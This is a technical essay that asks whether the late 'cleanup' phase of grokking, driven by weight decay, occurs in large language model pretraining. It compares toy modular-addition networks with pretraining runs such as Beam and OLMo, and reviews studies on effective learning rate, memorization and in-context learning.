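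- The training loss gets close to zero, so the weight penalty decides between circuits that fit the data equally well.
- The network sees the same examples thousands of times.
- The parameter norm sets the size of the logits.
- The circuits fall into two groups, one quick and inefficient and the other slow and efficient, with nothing in between.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to check these against a recent model. Beam, from the company Reflection, has 501 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens.

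| Condition | Addition modulo 113 (Nanda and colleagues) | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss near zero | Yes | No, because text is only partly predictable |
| Passes over the data | About 14,000 by the end of cleanup | 1.73 on average |
| Norm sets the size of the logits | Yes, there are no normalization layers | Mostly not: normalization before and after each attention and feed-forward layer, and logits capped at 30 |
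| Two separate groups of circuits | Rotation and stored answers | Unknown, but unlikely |

### Text that no circuit predicts perfectly

Every pair in modular addition has one right answer, so a network that fits its training pairs can always lower its loss by enlarging its logits. But the next word of a text is often uncertain. Suppose a phrase continues with one word 70% of the time and with another 30% of the time. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the first word's logit exceeds the second's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Doubling that difference raises the loss to 0.68. Here the data limit the size of the logits even without weight decay.

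Varma and colleagues caution that efficiency, as their theory uses it, is less well defined in realistic settings because the circuits don't reach perfect training accuracy. Efficiency compares the norms that two circuits need to do the same job. In a language model, one circuit may handle spelling and another grammar or arithmetic, so moving norm from one to the other changes what the model can predict. When thousands of circuits form at different times, the average loss can fall smoothly even if each replacement of one circuit by another is sudden.

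Varma and colleagues still expect the general ideas of circuits, efficiency and learning speed to carry over. They cite Singh and colleagues' work on induction heads, circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Models trained without weight decay later stopped using the ability these circuits provide and relied on answers stored in their weights, but with weight decay the ability remained strong. Varma and colleagues suspect that weight decay preserved the ability because continuing patterns is the more general method. They did not test this, and the result concerns which of two working methods survives, not a jump from failure to success on unseen data.

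### How often the model sees its data

Beam averaged 1.73 passes over its training data, but the number varied by type of data. Reflection made 2.32 passes over code and 2.11 over scientific text, but used only about 70% of its non-English web text. The models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion, although their mix may repeat some sources.

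Because pretraining makes so few passes over the data, memorizing an example does little to lower the loss. In modular addition, the model sees every training pair again at the next step, but a language model benefits from memorizing a passage only if that passage, or a close copy, appears again. On the first pass, the training loss is also measured on text the model hasn't yet learned from, so it is a kind of test loss.

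Weight decay seems to have a different effect when training data repeat. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) searched for the best λ in models of 30 million and 370 million parameters. The best value rose with the number of passes over the data and reached 1.6 for the smaller model, above the λ = 1 usually used for modular addition. This fits the idea that weight decay counteracts memorization when examples repeat. However, the sweep measured validation loss, so it can't show which circuits changed.

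In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on between 10,000 and 5 million images. They kept the total amount of training fixed, so the number of passes over the data ranged from 500 to one. With many passes, the network reached zero training error even with weight decay, but weight decay improved its test error. With one pass, there was no gap between training and test performance, and weight decay only seemed to speed up training slightly.

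Even with many passes over the training data, a small parameter norm did not by itself explain the benefit of weight decay. D'Angelo and colleagues found that some runs ended with the same training loss and the same parameter norm over the whole network, yet had different test errors depending on the learning rate. They attribute the improvement to gradient noise, which weight decay and a large learning rate sustain. The test error depended mainly on ηλ, the product of the learning rate and the weight decay coefficient, which also sets the pace of weight decay in grokking.

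### The total shrinkage

Weight decay shrinks weights less per step in pretraining than in a typical grokking run, where the rate is 0.1%, but many pretraining runs last for far more steps. The sum of ηλ over all steps determines how much a weight would shrink without gradient updates. A sum of 1 would reduce it to 37% of its original size, and a sum of 14 to less than a millionth.

The calculation must cover the whole schedule because the learning rate changes during a run. For example, *Delta-Matching* (2026), a study of training with 8-bit numbers, used λ = 0.1 for 28,610 steps. The learning rate rose to 0.0024 over 952 steps, stayed there until step 22,888, then fell linearly to zero. This is equivalent to about 25,270 steps at the peak rate, so the learning rate times λ, summed over the run, is 25,270 × 0.0024 × 0.1, or about 6.1.

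*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) uses the published training settings for OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The weight decay coefficient λ is also 0.1. The learning rate follows a cosine schedule set to fall from 0.0004 to 0.00004 over 2 trillion tokens, but training stopped after 200 billion.

For Beam, Reflection directly set the fraction by which weight decay shrinks the weights at each step. This fraction peaked at 0.00018 and followed the square of the learning-rate schedule. The warmup took 3,547 steps, or 0.75% of training, which implies about 473,000 steps in total.

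| Run | Largest shrinkage per step | Steps | Sum of ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition mod 97, λ = 1 (Truong and colleagues), until it grokked | 0.1% | 2,100 | 2.1 |
| Addition mod 113 (Nanda and colleagues), until the end of cleanup | 0.1% | 14,000 | 14 |
| GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, λ = 0.1 (D'Angelo and colleagues) | 0.006% | 50,000 | 1.6 |
| OLMo-1B settings, stopped early (*The Finetuner's Fallacy*) | 0.004% | 47,700 | 1.9 |
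| *Delta-Matching* | 0.024% | 28,610 | 6.1 |
| OLMo-1B settings, full schedule | 0.004% | 477,000 | 10.5 |
| Beam | 0.018% | 473,000 | 32 |

By this measure, the longer pretraining runs have as much weight decay as the grokking runs, and Beam has more than twice as much as the run by Nanda and colleagues. If weight decay doesn't produce a cleanup in such models, too little time is unlikely to be the reason.

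These calculations leave out the gradient's opposing effect and the weights that training recipes exempt from decay. A smaller shrinkage per step is easier for the gradient to undo, so a circuit that lowers the loss only slightly can survive more easily in Beam than in a toy network. Reflection applied weight decay to everything except biases (added constants) and gains (learned multipliers in the normalization layers). *Delta-Matching* also exempted the embedding, which doubled as the output matrix. On modular addition, the embedding and output matrices are the ones whose weights concentrated on a few frequencies during cleanup.

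### Lower training loss and fewer crashes

D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for 50,000 steps of 256 sequences each. Runs with weight decay of λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3 ended with a lower training loss than a run with λ = 0. If weight decay worked as a regularizer here, it should raise the training loss or leave it unchanged, and narrow the gap between training and test loss. That gap was close to zero even without weight decay, so there was almost no overfitting to prevent.

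Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed the same effect in larger models, where weight decay lowered training loss by about 0.02, but only after roughly 80% of training. D'Angelo and colleagues reproduced the improvement with an L2 penalty in place of decoupled weight decay, and saw a similar one with plain gradient descent with momentum, so the improvement doesn't depend on AdamW. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the λ with the lowest pretraining loss on held-out text can be the customary 0.1 or larger, depending on the training regime.

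D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the late benefit to a higher effective learning rate (η divided by the parameter norm), which weight decay maintains by limiting the norm's growth. The larger steps move the network away from its random start faster, but they also amplify the noise in the gradient estimated from each batch of text. Early in training, this noise hides the extra progress. When the schedule lowers the learning rate near the end, the noise fades and the extra progress appears as a lower loss.

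They tested this by training without weight decay and adjusting the learning rate at each step to reproduce the effective learning rate of the runs with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3. The whole loss curve then matched, but only with 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format commonly used to train language models, the adjusted runs broke down partway through training.

Weight decay also prevented divergence at an ordinary learning rate. With sequences of 1,024 tokens and η = 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without weight decay diverged late in training, and their loss did not recover. Training was stable in bfloat16 with weight decay, and in 32-bit precision without it. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 also prevented the divergence but slowed training. D'Angelo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not run large-scale experiments, so the stability result in particular may depend on the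 model and the settings.

### Weight decay as a rising learning rate

When a normalization layer makes a network's predictions independent of the scale of a weight matrix W, the network is called scale invariant in W. In this idealized case, weight decay is exactly equivalent to a learning-rate schedule, an observation that D'Angelo and colleagues credit to Li and Arora.

Take an algorithm that uses only the sign of each gradient, a common stand-in for Adam. Let d = ηλ be the fraction that weight decay removes per step and U the update:

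W_{t+1} = (1 − d) W_t − η U_t

Now follow the rescaled matrix V_t = W_t / (1 − d)^t. Dividing the equation by (1 − d)^(t+1) gives

V_{t+1} = V_t − [η / (1 − d)^(t+1)] U_t

V always points in the same direction as W, so both networks make the same predictions. Rescaling the weights changes the size of the gradient but not its sign, so U is the same too. The second equation has no weight decay, but its learning rate grows exponentially. At d = 0.001, the learning rate reaches about 2.7 times its initial value after 1,000 steps and 22,000 times after 10,000.

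In this case a penalty on the norm can't favour one solution over another, because every set of predictions is available at every norm. The norm does control how fast the direction changes, and weight decay settles that too. Reflection's engineers worked this out for Beam. If the updates are roughly at right angles to the weights, as they are on average in a scale-invariant network, each step changes the squared norm of a matrix in two ways. Weight decay removes about 2d‖W‖², and the update adds η²‖U‖². The two balance when

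‖W‖² = η²‖U‖² / (2d)

so the size of each step relative to the weights is

η‖U‖ / ‖W‖ = √(2d)

At Beam's peak shrinkage of 0.00018, the relative step is 1.9%. Changing the learning rate η while holding d fixed doesn't change the relative step, because doubling η also doubles the norm. When the engineers multiplied the learning rate by 0.5 to 1.4 in smaller versions of the model, holding d fixed, the validation loss was generally flat, unlike the time to grok in toy networks without normalization.

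### Matching the effective learning rate

Real transformers are not scale invariant. A layer's output is added to the signal that bypasses the layer, so enlarging the layer's weights changes the balance between the two. Enlarging the output matrix enlarges the logits. The idealized result therefore may not fully hold in practice, and *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how far it does.

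Researchers trained pairs of models from the same starting weights on the same text in the same order. After warmup, one run followed an ordinary learning-rate schedule. In the other, the learning rate rose steadily, fell steadily or oscillated, and the researchers rescaled each weight matrix after every step to keep the ratio of the learning rate to that matrix's norm the same as in the first run. If the norm affected training separately from this ratio, the loss curves should have drifted apart.

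The losses barely differed across 26 comparisons, with a median difference of 0.0025 and every difference below 0.005. By comparison, changing the random starting weights of a 124-million-parameter model shifted its loss by 0.011 on average, and changing the order of the text shifted it by 0.016. The models had between 124 million and about a billion parameters, and the tests covered three collections of web text and three training algorithms, including AdamW.

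For weight decay, the researchers used a stricter test. Their reference was a 124-million-parameter model with the Llama architecture, trained on the FineWeb collection with AdamW at λ = 0.1. They then trained a second model with λ = 0, leaving its norm free to grow, and changed only its learning rate. Its loss deviated substantially from the reference under the original schedule, but differed by 0.0048 on average under the adjusted one. The adjusted learning rate climbed to about 0.04, more than 20 times the ordinary peak of 0.0018, roughly as the idealized equation predicts. The match also worked in the other direction, with the λ = 0 run as the reference.

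The agreement depends on the architecture. The standard models included QK-Norm, which normalizes the vectors that attention compares, and learnable gains in their other normalization layers. Removing QK-Norm increased the average difference from 0.0023 to 0.0052. Fixing the remaining gains as well increased it to 0.018, about the difference produced by changing the order of the text. Fixing the gains makes a network closer to scale invariant, so scale invariance alone can't explain the agreement. Liu, Zheng and colleagues don't know the mechanism. They suspect that other parts of the network compensate for changes in the norm after some delay, because the agreement also weakened when the learning rate and norm swung faster.

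One of their experiments is especially hard to reconcile with the view that a small norm is good in itself, because it shows that a larger norm at the right time can help pretraining. They made the norm follow that of a run with λ = 0.3 early on, then grow faster than weight decay would have allowed. The faster growth lowered the effective learning rate near the end, and the final loss was lower than with weight decay.

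### Whether old memories still fade

A weaker form of cleanup could still occur in pretraining, though neither D'Angelo and colleagues nor Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested the argument for it. Weight decay multiplies what a model learned at one step by 1 − d at every later step, so that contribution fades relative to newer ones unless later gradients renew it. The same happens when a rising learning rate replaces weight decay, because the old contribution keeps its size while new ones grow, and its share of the weights falls by the same factor. After 1,000 steps at d = 0.001, the old contribution has shrunk to 0.37 beside new updates of size 1 under weight decay, or stayed at 1 beside new updates of size 2.7 under the rising learning rate.

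Weight decay may gradually remove whatever the training data don't keep reinforcing, even where a norm penalty is meaningless. Nearly every batch reinforces a circuit for grammar, but no later batch reinforces the memory of a passage that the model saw once. This would favour circuits that help predict many texts.

In the theory of Varma and colleagues, the memorizing circuit disappears during cleanup in grokking because a more efficient circuit can do its job. In pretraining, a circuit's survival depends on how often the data use it, whatever its norm. A correct general rule that few texts need would fade just as a memorized sentence does, while a sentence copied across thousands of web pages would survive. New learning can also overwrite old memories without weight decay, which would make the two effects hard to separate.

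Beam's weight decay followed the square of the learning-rate schedule, so most of the shrinkage came early. If nothing renewed it, a contribution to the weights made a quarter of the way through training would shrink more than 100,000-fold by the end. One made halfway through would shrink about 11-fold, and one made three-quarters of the way through would shrink by only 9%. Very little decay would therefore remain to drive a late cleanup like the one on modular addition.

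### Equal loss and different circuits

The matching experiments show that, in models of up to about a billion parameters with the right normalization, weight decay affects the loss almost entirely through the effective learning rate. They provide much less evidence about its effect on circuits. Liu, Zheng and colleagues limit their claim to the loss, and note that models with the same loss curve may still differ in their weights, internal representations and performance on other tasks.

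The loss can stay flat while a network's circuits change, as it did while the rotation circuit formed in the network of Nanda and colleagues. Averaging the loss over ordinary text can also hide the removal of a circuit. Suppose a circuit matters for one token in 2,000 and reduces the loss on that token from 10 to nearly 0. Removing it would raise the average loss by 0.005, about the difference between the λ = 0.1 run and its matched partner. A model could lose many rarer abilities or memorized passages without a visible change in the loss curve.

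Researchers could look for such differences directly by comparing how well a matched pair of models, one with weight decay and one without, reproduce passages seen once early in training. If the dilution argument is right, both should forget the passages at about the same rate. A third model, with λ = 0 and the ordinary learning-rate schedule, should retain more of them because its growing norm makes later updates relatively small.

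## Signs of late cleanup in larger models

There appears to be no published experiment that trains matched language models with and without weight decay and then compares how well they recall passages they saw once. Several studies do look for grokking outside small arithmetic tasks. Their results bear on three separate claims:

- A model starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data.
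- Memorization fades late in training.
- Weight decay, or a falling parameter norm, causes either change.

A study can support one of these without supporting the others. *Omnigrok*, for instance, shows a delay in its image and film-review experiments, but the researchers produced it by choosing large starting weights.

### Checkpoints from a language model

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) report delayed generalization in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters trained with roughly one pass over its text. Each layer of OLMoE contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers studied ten equally spaced checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and 10,000 pretraining samples from each of four domains: math, code, commonsense and chemistry.

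They dated memorization by the loss on each sample, averaged over its tokens. A sample counts as memorized from checkpoint t if, at t and at every later checkpoint s,

loss(s) ≤ ε and |loss(s) − loss(final)| ≤ δ

with δ = 0.05. They tuned ε for each domain so that 20–25% of the samples qualified before the last checkpoint.

To find when the model generalized, Li and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmark questions, excluding the 10% most likely to have appeared in training. They counted a question as learned from the point after which the model almost always answered it correctly. They then grouped training samples by when their loss settled and questions by when they were learned, and paired the groups with the most similar text. In the four math pairs they show, accuracy rose well after the loss on the matching training samples had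 settled, and the delay was longer for samples that settled later. They call this local grokking because the timing differs from group to group.

"Memorized" overstates how well the model knew these samples. In a check on the chemistry data, ε ranged from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 1.5 means that the model gives each correct token a typical probability of about 22%, whereas reciting a passage would take close to 100%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a sample can settle before the model has trained on it. The dates therefore probably mark when the model became able to predict a certain kind of text. If so, the delay is between two forms of generalization, predicting similar text and answering questions about it. The researchers also kept only questions that the model ended up answering reliably, so accuracy in every group had to rise at some point. Only the timing of the rise is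 informative, and with ten checkpoints it is known only coarsely.

The definition also excludes passages that the model learned and later forgot, because they would fail the condition on δ.

The routing data give better evidence that the model kept changing internally. A sample's pathway is the list of experts that carry most of the routing weight in each layer. Li and colleagues compared pairs of pathways by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. After a group's loss had settled, the pathways of its samples grew more alike, especially in the early layers, but less alike in the last layer. Pathways for math and code showed no steady trend towards each other. The model seems to have reorganized how it processed related texts while the loss stayed flat, much as the rotation circuit in Nanda and colleagues' network grew during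 a flat stretch of training.

Edit distance also correlated with benchmark accuracy, at between −0.93 and −0.98 across the four domains. These correlations come from at most ten checkpoints of a single run, and any two quantities that change steadily over a run will correlate strongly. Another measure compares the experts chosen in neighbouring layers for one sample. Its published formula gives lower values to smoother routing, yet the paper treats a positive correlation with accuracy as a sign of smoother routing, so either the formula or the interpretation must have the wrong sign.

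Li and colleagues used parameter norms only to compare how fast different types of weight settled. The router's weights settled fastest and the experts' slowest. They did not relate the norm to generalization, and they could not vary λ because they had only one training run. Their study supports a delay of some kind but offers no evidence that weight decay or a smaller norm contributed to it.

### Learning to combine facts

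*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports much clearer evidence of grokking in a transformer trained on invented facts. The network had eight layers and the same design as GPT-2, and was trained with weight decay λ = 0.1. It had to combine two facts it had learned, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964", to complete "Barack's wife is born in".

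The dataset had 2,000 people or things with 20 single facts each, 40,000 in total. The researchers trained the network on all the single facts and on some of the combinations that follow from 95% of them. They tested it on unseen combinations of that 95%, and on combinations of the other 5%, facts that appeared in training only on their own.

Training accuracy passed 99% at around step 14,000. By then, accuracy on unseen combinations of the familiar facts had not exceeded 9.2%, and it approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. The network had not generalized to combinations of the other 5% of facts after 2 million steps.

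Wang and colleagues traced the circuit by replacing one internal activation at a time with the activation from a slightly different question and checking whether the answer changed. In the final network, the lower layers look up the first fact and find the linking person, Michelle, and the upper layers look up the second fact. The activations already contained the linking person when training accuracy levelled off, but they had little influence on the answer until the network grokked. The researchers conclude that the network mostly recalled whole combinations until then and learned the second lookup late.

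They explain the change by circuit efficiency, using the number of stored facts as a stand-in for norm. A memorizing circuit stores every single fact and every combination in the training data. The general circuit stores each single fact at most twice, once for each lookup. If φ is the number of training combinations per single fact, N single facts cost the memorizing circuit (1 + φ)N entries and the general circuit at most 2N. With the 38,000 facts that appear in combinations, this gives:

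| φ | Entries in the memorizing circuit | Entries in the general circuit, at most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 243,200 | 76,000 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 380,000 | 76,000 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 722,000 | 76,000 | 9.5 |

N cancels in the ratio, which fits two reported results. Increasing φ made the network generalize sooner, and at φ = 18 it reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen combinations before it finished fitting the training data. Adding more people while keeping φ fixed left the gap between training and test accuracy about the same.

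This finding is better seen as a refinement of the idea of a critical dataset size, although Wang and colleagues present it as a correction. In modular addition, each new pair adds only to what the memorizing circuit must store. Here, each new person adds single facts that both circuits must store, and only the extra combinations put memorization at a relative disadvantage. The argument of Varma and colleagues leads to the same conclusion once it includes what the general circuit must store.

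The stronger the weight decay, the sooner the network grokked, as the efficiency explanation implies. If the learning rate η stayed at its peak of 0.0001, the timescale 1/(ηλ) would be 100,000 steps. The rise to nearly 100% would then have taken about seven times that long, which again suggests that decay time sets a lower limit on the delay but doesn't account for all of it. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the norm, because stronger weight decay also raises the effective learning rate in a network with normalization layers. Wang and colleagues also didn't measure the norm of either circuit.

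The failure on the remaining 5% also has little to do with the norm. Nothing in training pushes the upper layers to store a second copy of a fact that never appears as the second step of a combination, and weight decay would penalize that copy. When the first four and last four layers shared weights, so that one copy could serve both lookups, the network did generalize to these facts, though much more slowly.

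On another task, comparing an attribute such as age between two people, the ordinary network generalized to held-out facts without shared weights, again late in training. It looked up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. Whether a network generalized to new facts depended on the layout of its circuit.

This work shows delayed generalization and an effect of λ, but it provides only indirect evidence that memorization disappears, because it tracked the growth of the general circuit without measuring what remained of the stored combinations. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), which studied similar reasoning in a transformer with shared weights, casts doubt on the idea that the general circuit simply replaces the memorizing one. On familiar facts, networks that had not grokked followed the same reasoning path as networks that had. The paper describes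 grokking as fitting memorized facts into a structure that already exists. It also reports that a general circuit can form without grokking and that a grokked network does not always use one. The difference in architecture may explain some of the disagreement.

### An ability that fades

General methods can also disappear late in training. In-context learning is the ability to do a task from examples in the input, without any change to the weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a network can acquire this ability and then lose it while its training loss is still falling.

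Researchers trained 12-layer transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images and one unlabelled image. Three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled one, so the network could copy the label from them. But each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorize the labels. To test for copying, they randomly relabelled two characters as 0 and 1, which made memorized labels useless.

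Accuracy on this test rose and then faded over runs of up to 50 million steps, as the network came to rely on memorized labels. The network saw only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, less than one full pass over its data, but the same 32,000 images came up repeatedly in new arrangements. Phrases and facts can likewise recur in language-model pretraining even when whole documents don't.

An L2 penalty slowed the loss of in-context learning, and at some strengths prevented it for the length of the runs, while the memorized labels faded instead. With a coefficient above 0.0001, in-context learning still faded and the network never learned the labels. Singh and colleagues inferred that in-context learning needs a smaller norm than memorizing. Varma and colleagues interpreted the result as a case of circuit efficiency.

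Experiments that varied the data only partly support this reading. With more characters to memorize, in-context learning faded more gradually, as expected if memorizing more characters is harder. With more images of each character, it faded faster, although there were more images to store. In a comparison of two datasets of 256,000 images each, in-context learning lasted better with 12,800 characters and 20 images of each than with 1,600 characters and 160 images of each. The number of examples is therefore not the only factor, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the frequency of each character may matter.

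Penalizing only some of the weights gave more complicated results. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) reproduced the fading in a one-layer transformer with an attention head followed by a feed-forward network (MLP). The table combines their result with those for the 12-layer network.

| Network | Weights under the penalty | In-context learning |
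|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | none | fades |
| 12 layers | all, at moderate strength | lasts |
| 12 layers | attention layers only | fades |
| 12 layers | MLP layers only | fades less |
| one layer | attention head more heavily than the MLP | fades |

Nguyen and Reddy explain the last row with a model in which the attention head copies labels from context, the MLP memorizes them, and the output is the sum of the two. Copying soon removes most of the loss, which slows memorization but doesn't stop it. Once the MLP has memorized the labels, the remaining loss gradient is too small to maintain the attention head, so regularization shrinks the head, removing the general method. Weight decay therefore favours general circuits only if it is applied to the right weights. The theory of Varma and colleagues meets this condition by applying the same λ to all weights.

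Nguyen and Reddy also found that the method the network learned first depended on how many items it had to memorize, with a sharp change at about 10,000. They attribute this to the relative speeds at which the network learns the two methods, rather than to a limit on what the MLP can store. Song and Ye explained grokking in a similar way.

Later work suggests that the two methods are not separate circuits. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer. In-context learning was eventually replaced by a hybrid method, in which the network had memorized each character's label but gave that label only if it also appeared in the input. Both methods used nearly the same second-layer attention heads, and the switch took place in the first layer. When the researchers replaced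 the second layer of networks from earlier in training with the one from the end of the run, the networks behaved almost the same as before.

This undermines the idea that norm moves from one circuit to another, because penalizing the second layer would affect both. Changing only the data also made in-context learning last. When the unlabelled image was identical to one of the labelled images, instead of a different drawing of the same character, the memorized labels lost their advantage. If the drawings differ, memorized labels may simply work slightly better than an imperfect match, whatever their norm.

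None of these experiments used a full language model, which Singh and colleagues name as the main limitation of the 2023 work. They noted that weight decay helped the models trained by Hoffmann and colleagues only late in training, and wondered whether it prevents in-context learning from fading. D'Angelo and colleagues later reproduced the benefit by adjusting the learning rate alone, so circuits aren't needed to explain it.

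### Which weights hold memorized text

A cleanup like the one on modular addition would require memorized text to depend on weights that the model can lose while keeping its general abilities. Experiments on Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, suggest that memorized text partly depends on such weights.

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) continued training a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on data that repeated one sequence at fixed intervals. In some runs, the researchers allowed only the MLP layers or only the attention heads to change. When the sequence appeared in one of every 10,000 examples, a model with frozen attention heads still memorized 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as a fully trainable model. When it appeared in one of every 50,000, neither partly frozen model memorized it. The paper concludes that memorization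 requires changes to the MLP layers, while the model can mostly reuse its existing attention heads. This fits the finding that penalizing the MLP layers discourages memorized labels.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed memorization across Pythia's pretraining. Much of it happened very early, before the models had basic general abilities. Intervening on a small set of weights that had been influential early on, mostly in the lower attention and MLP layers, removed memorization from the final model. These weights were therefore still important at the end of training, so ordinary training with weight decay had not cleaned them up.

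The paper also measured how each training update affected the memorized sequences. For sequences that appear many times in the data, updates from weight decay and from other training text both tended to weaken the memory, and more strongly than for rare sequences. The researchers take this to mean that repetition helps the model avoid forgetting. These measurements are the most direct evidence that weight decay opposes memorization in a real language model. They fit the idea that a model keeps a memory only if the data keep reinforcing it, and they show that weight decay is not the only thing that weakens it. But they describe the direction of updates in existing runs, so they can't show how much more the models would have memorized with a smaller λ.

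*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) separates memorization from other abilities using the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. In one example, the original model completed a fragment of a web page with "item has been saved to read later from any device". After an edit based on K-FAC, a standard approximation of curvature, the model wrote a similar but different phrase about saving an item. It continued a list of numbers rising in tens in almost the same way as before. After an edit with another method, BSN, the model completed the web-page text by repeating the word "measure". These few examples suggest that an edit can disturb recited text and leave a simple pattern intact.

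Curvature may also be linked to weight decay, though this is speculative. In the two-weight model of gradient flow, weight decay could freely shrink only the direction that did not affect the training loss. A memory of one rare passage affects the loss on a few tokens out of trillions, so the average loss should be almost flat in that memory's direction, and the loss gradient would do little to counter weight decay there. One could test this by comparing models trained at different values of λ and checking whether the weights that the curvature edit removes are smaller in models with stronger decay.

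### The nearest test of weight decay

The closest published experiment seems to be one in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, which varied λ in pretraining and measured how far each finished model overfitted its training data. The researchers computed

gap = loss on held-out text − loss on training text

using the final model for both, since the loss recorded during a first pass is itself a kind of test loss. A model with no memory of its training text would have a gap of about zero.

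The gap shrank steadily as λ increased. Because the researchers chose λ, this is stronger evidence for an effect of weight decay than any comparison of checkpoints from one run. The paper also cites Bordt and colleagues (2025), who came closer to testing recall and found that weight decay can make a model forget individual benchmark questions it saw during pretraining.

The evidence still doesn't establish a cleanup, for three reasons. The gap is measured on the finished model, so it doesn't show whether strong weight decay removed memories that had already formed or prevented them from forming. It is also an average over all text, so a small gap could come from many slightly familiar passages or a few that the model can recite. Finally, a smaller gap doesn't imply that a general circuit replaced the memories, or that performance on new text jumped late in training.

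The experiment also can't separate a penalty on large norms from the higher effective learning rate that stronger decay brings.

Switching weight decay off partway through training would not settle the question either, because early decay continues to affect how fast a model changes long after it stops. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) tested this in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, using Muon, a recent alternative to Adam. When the decay stopped, the weight norms were 12–16% of those in a run that never had any, and at the end of training they were still only 60–66% as large. In a model with 162 million parameters, the steps also remained larger relative to the weights than in a run without decay until training ended. At update 2,800, the weights were smaller by a factor of 1.17, but the relative steps were larger by a factor of only 1.07. If such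 a model recalled less of its early text, the cause could be the decay itself or the larger steps that followed.
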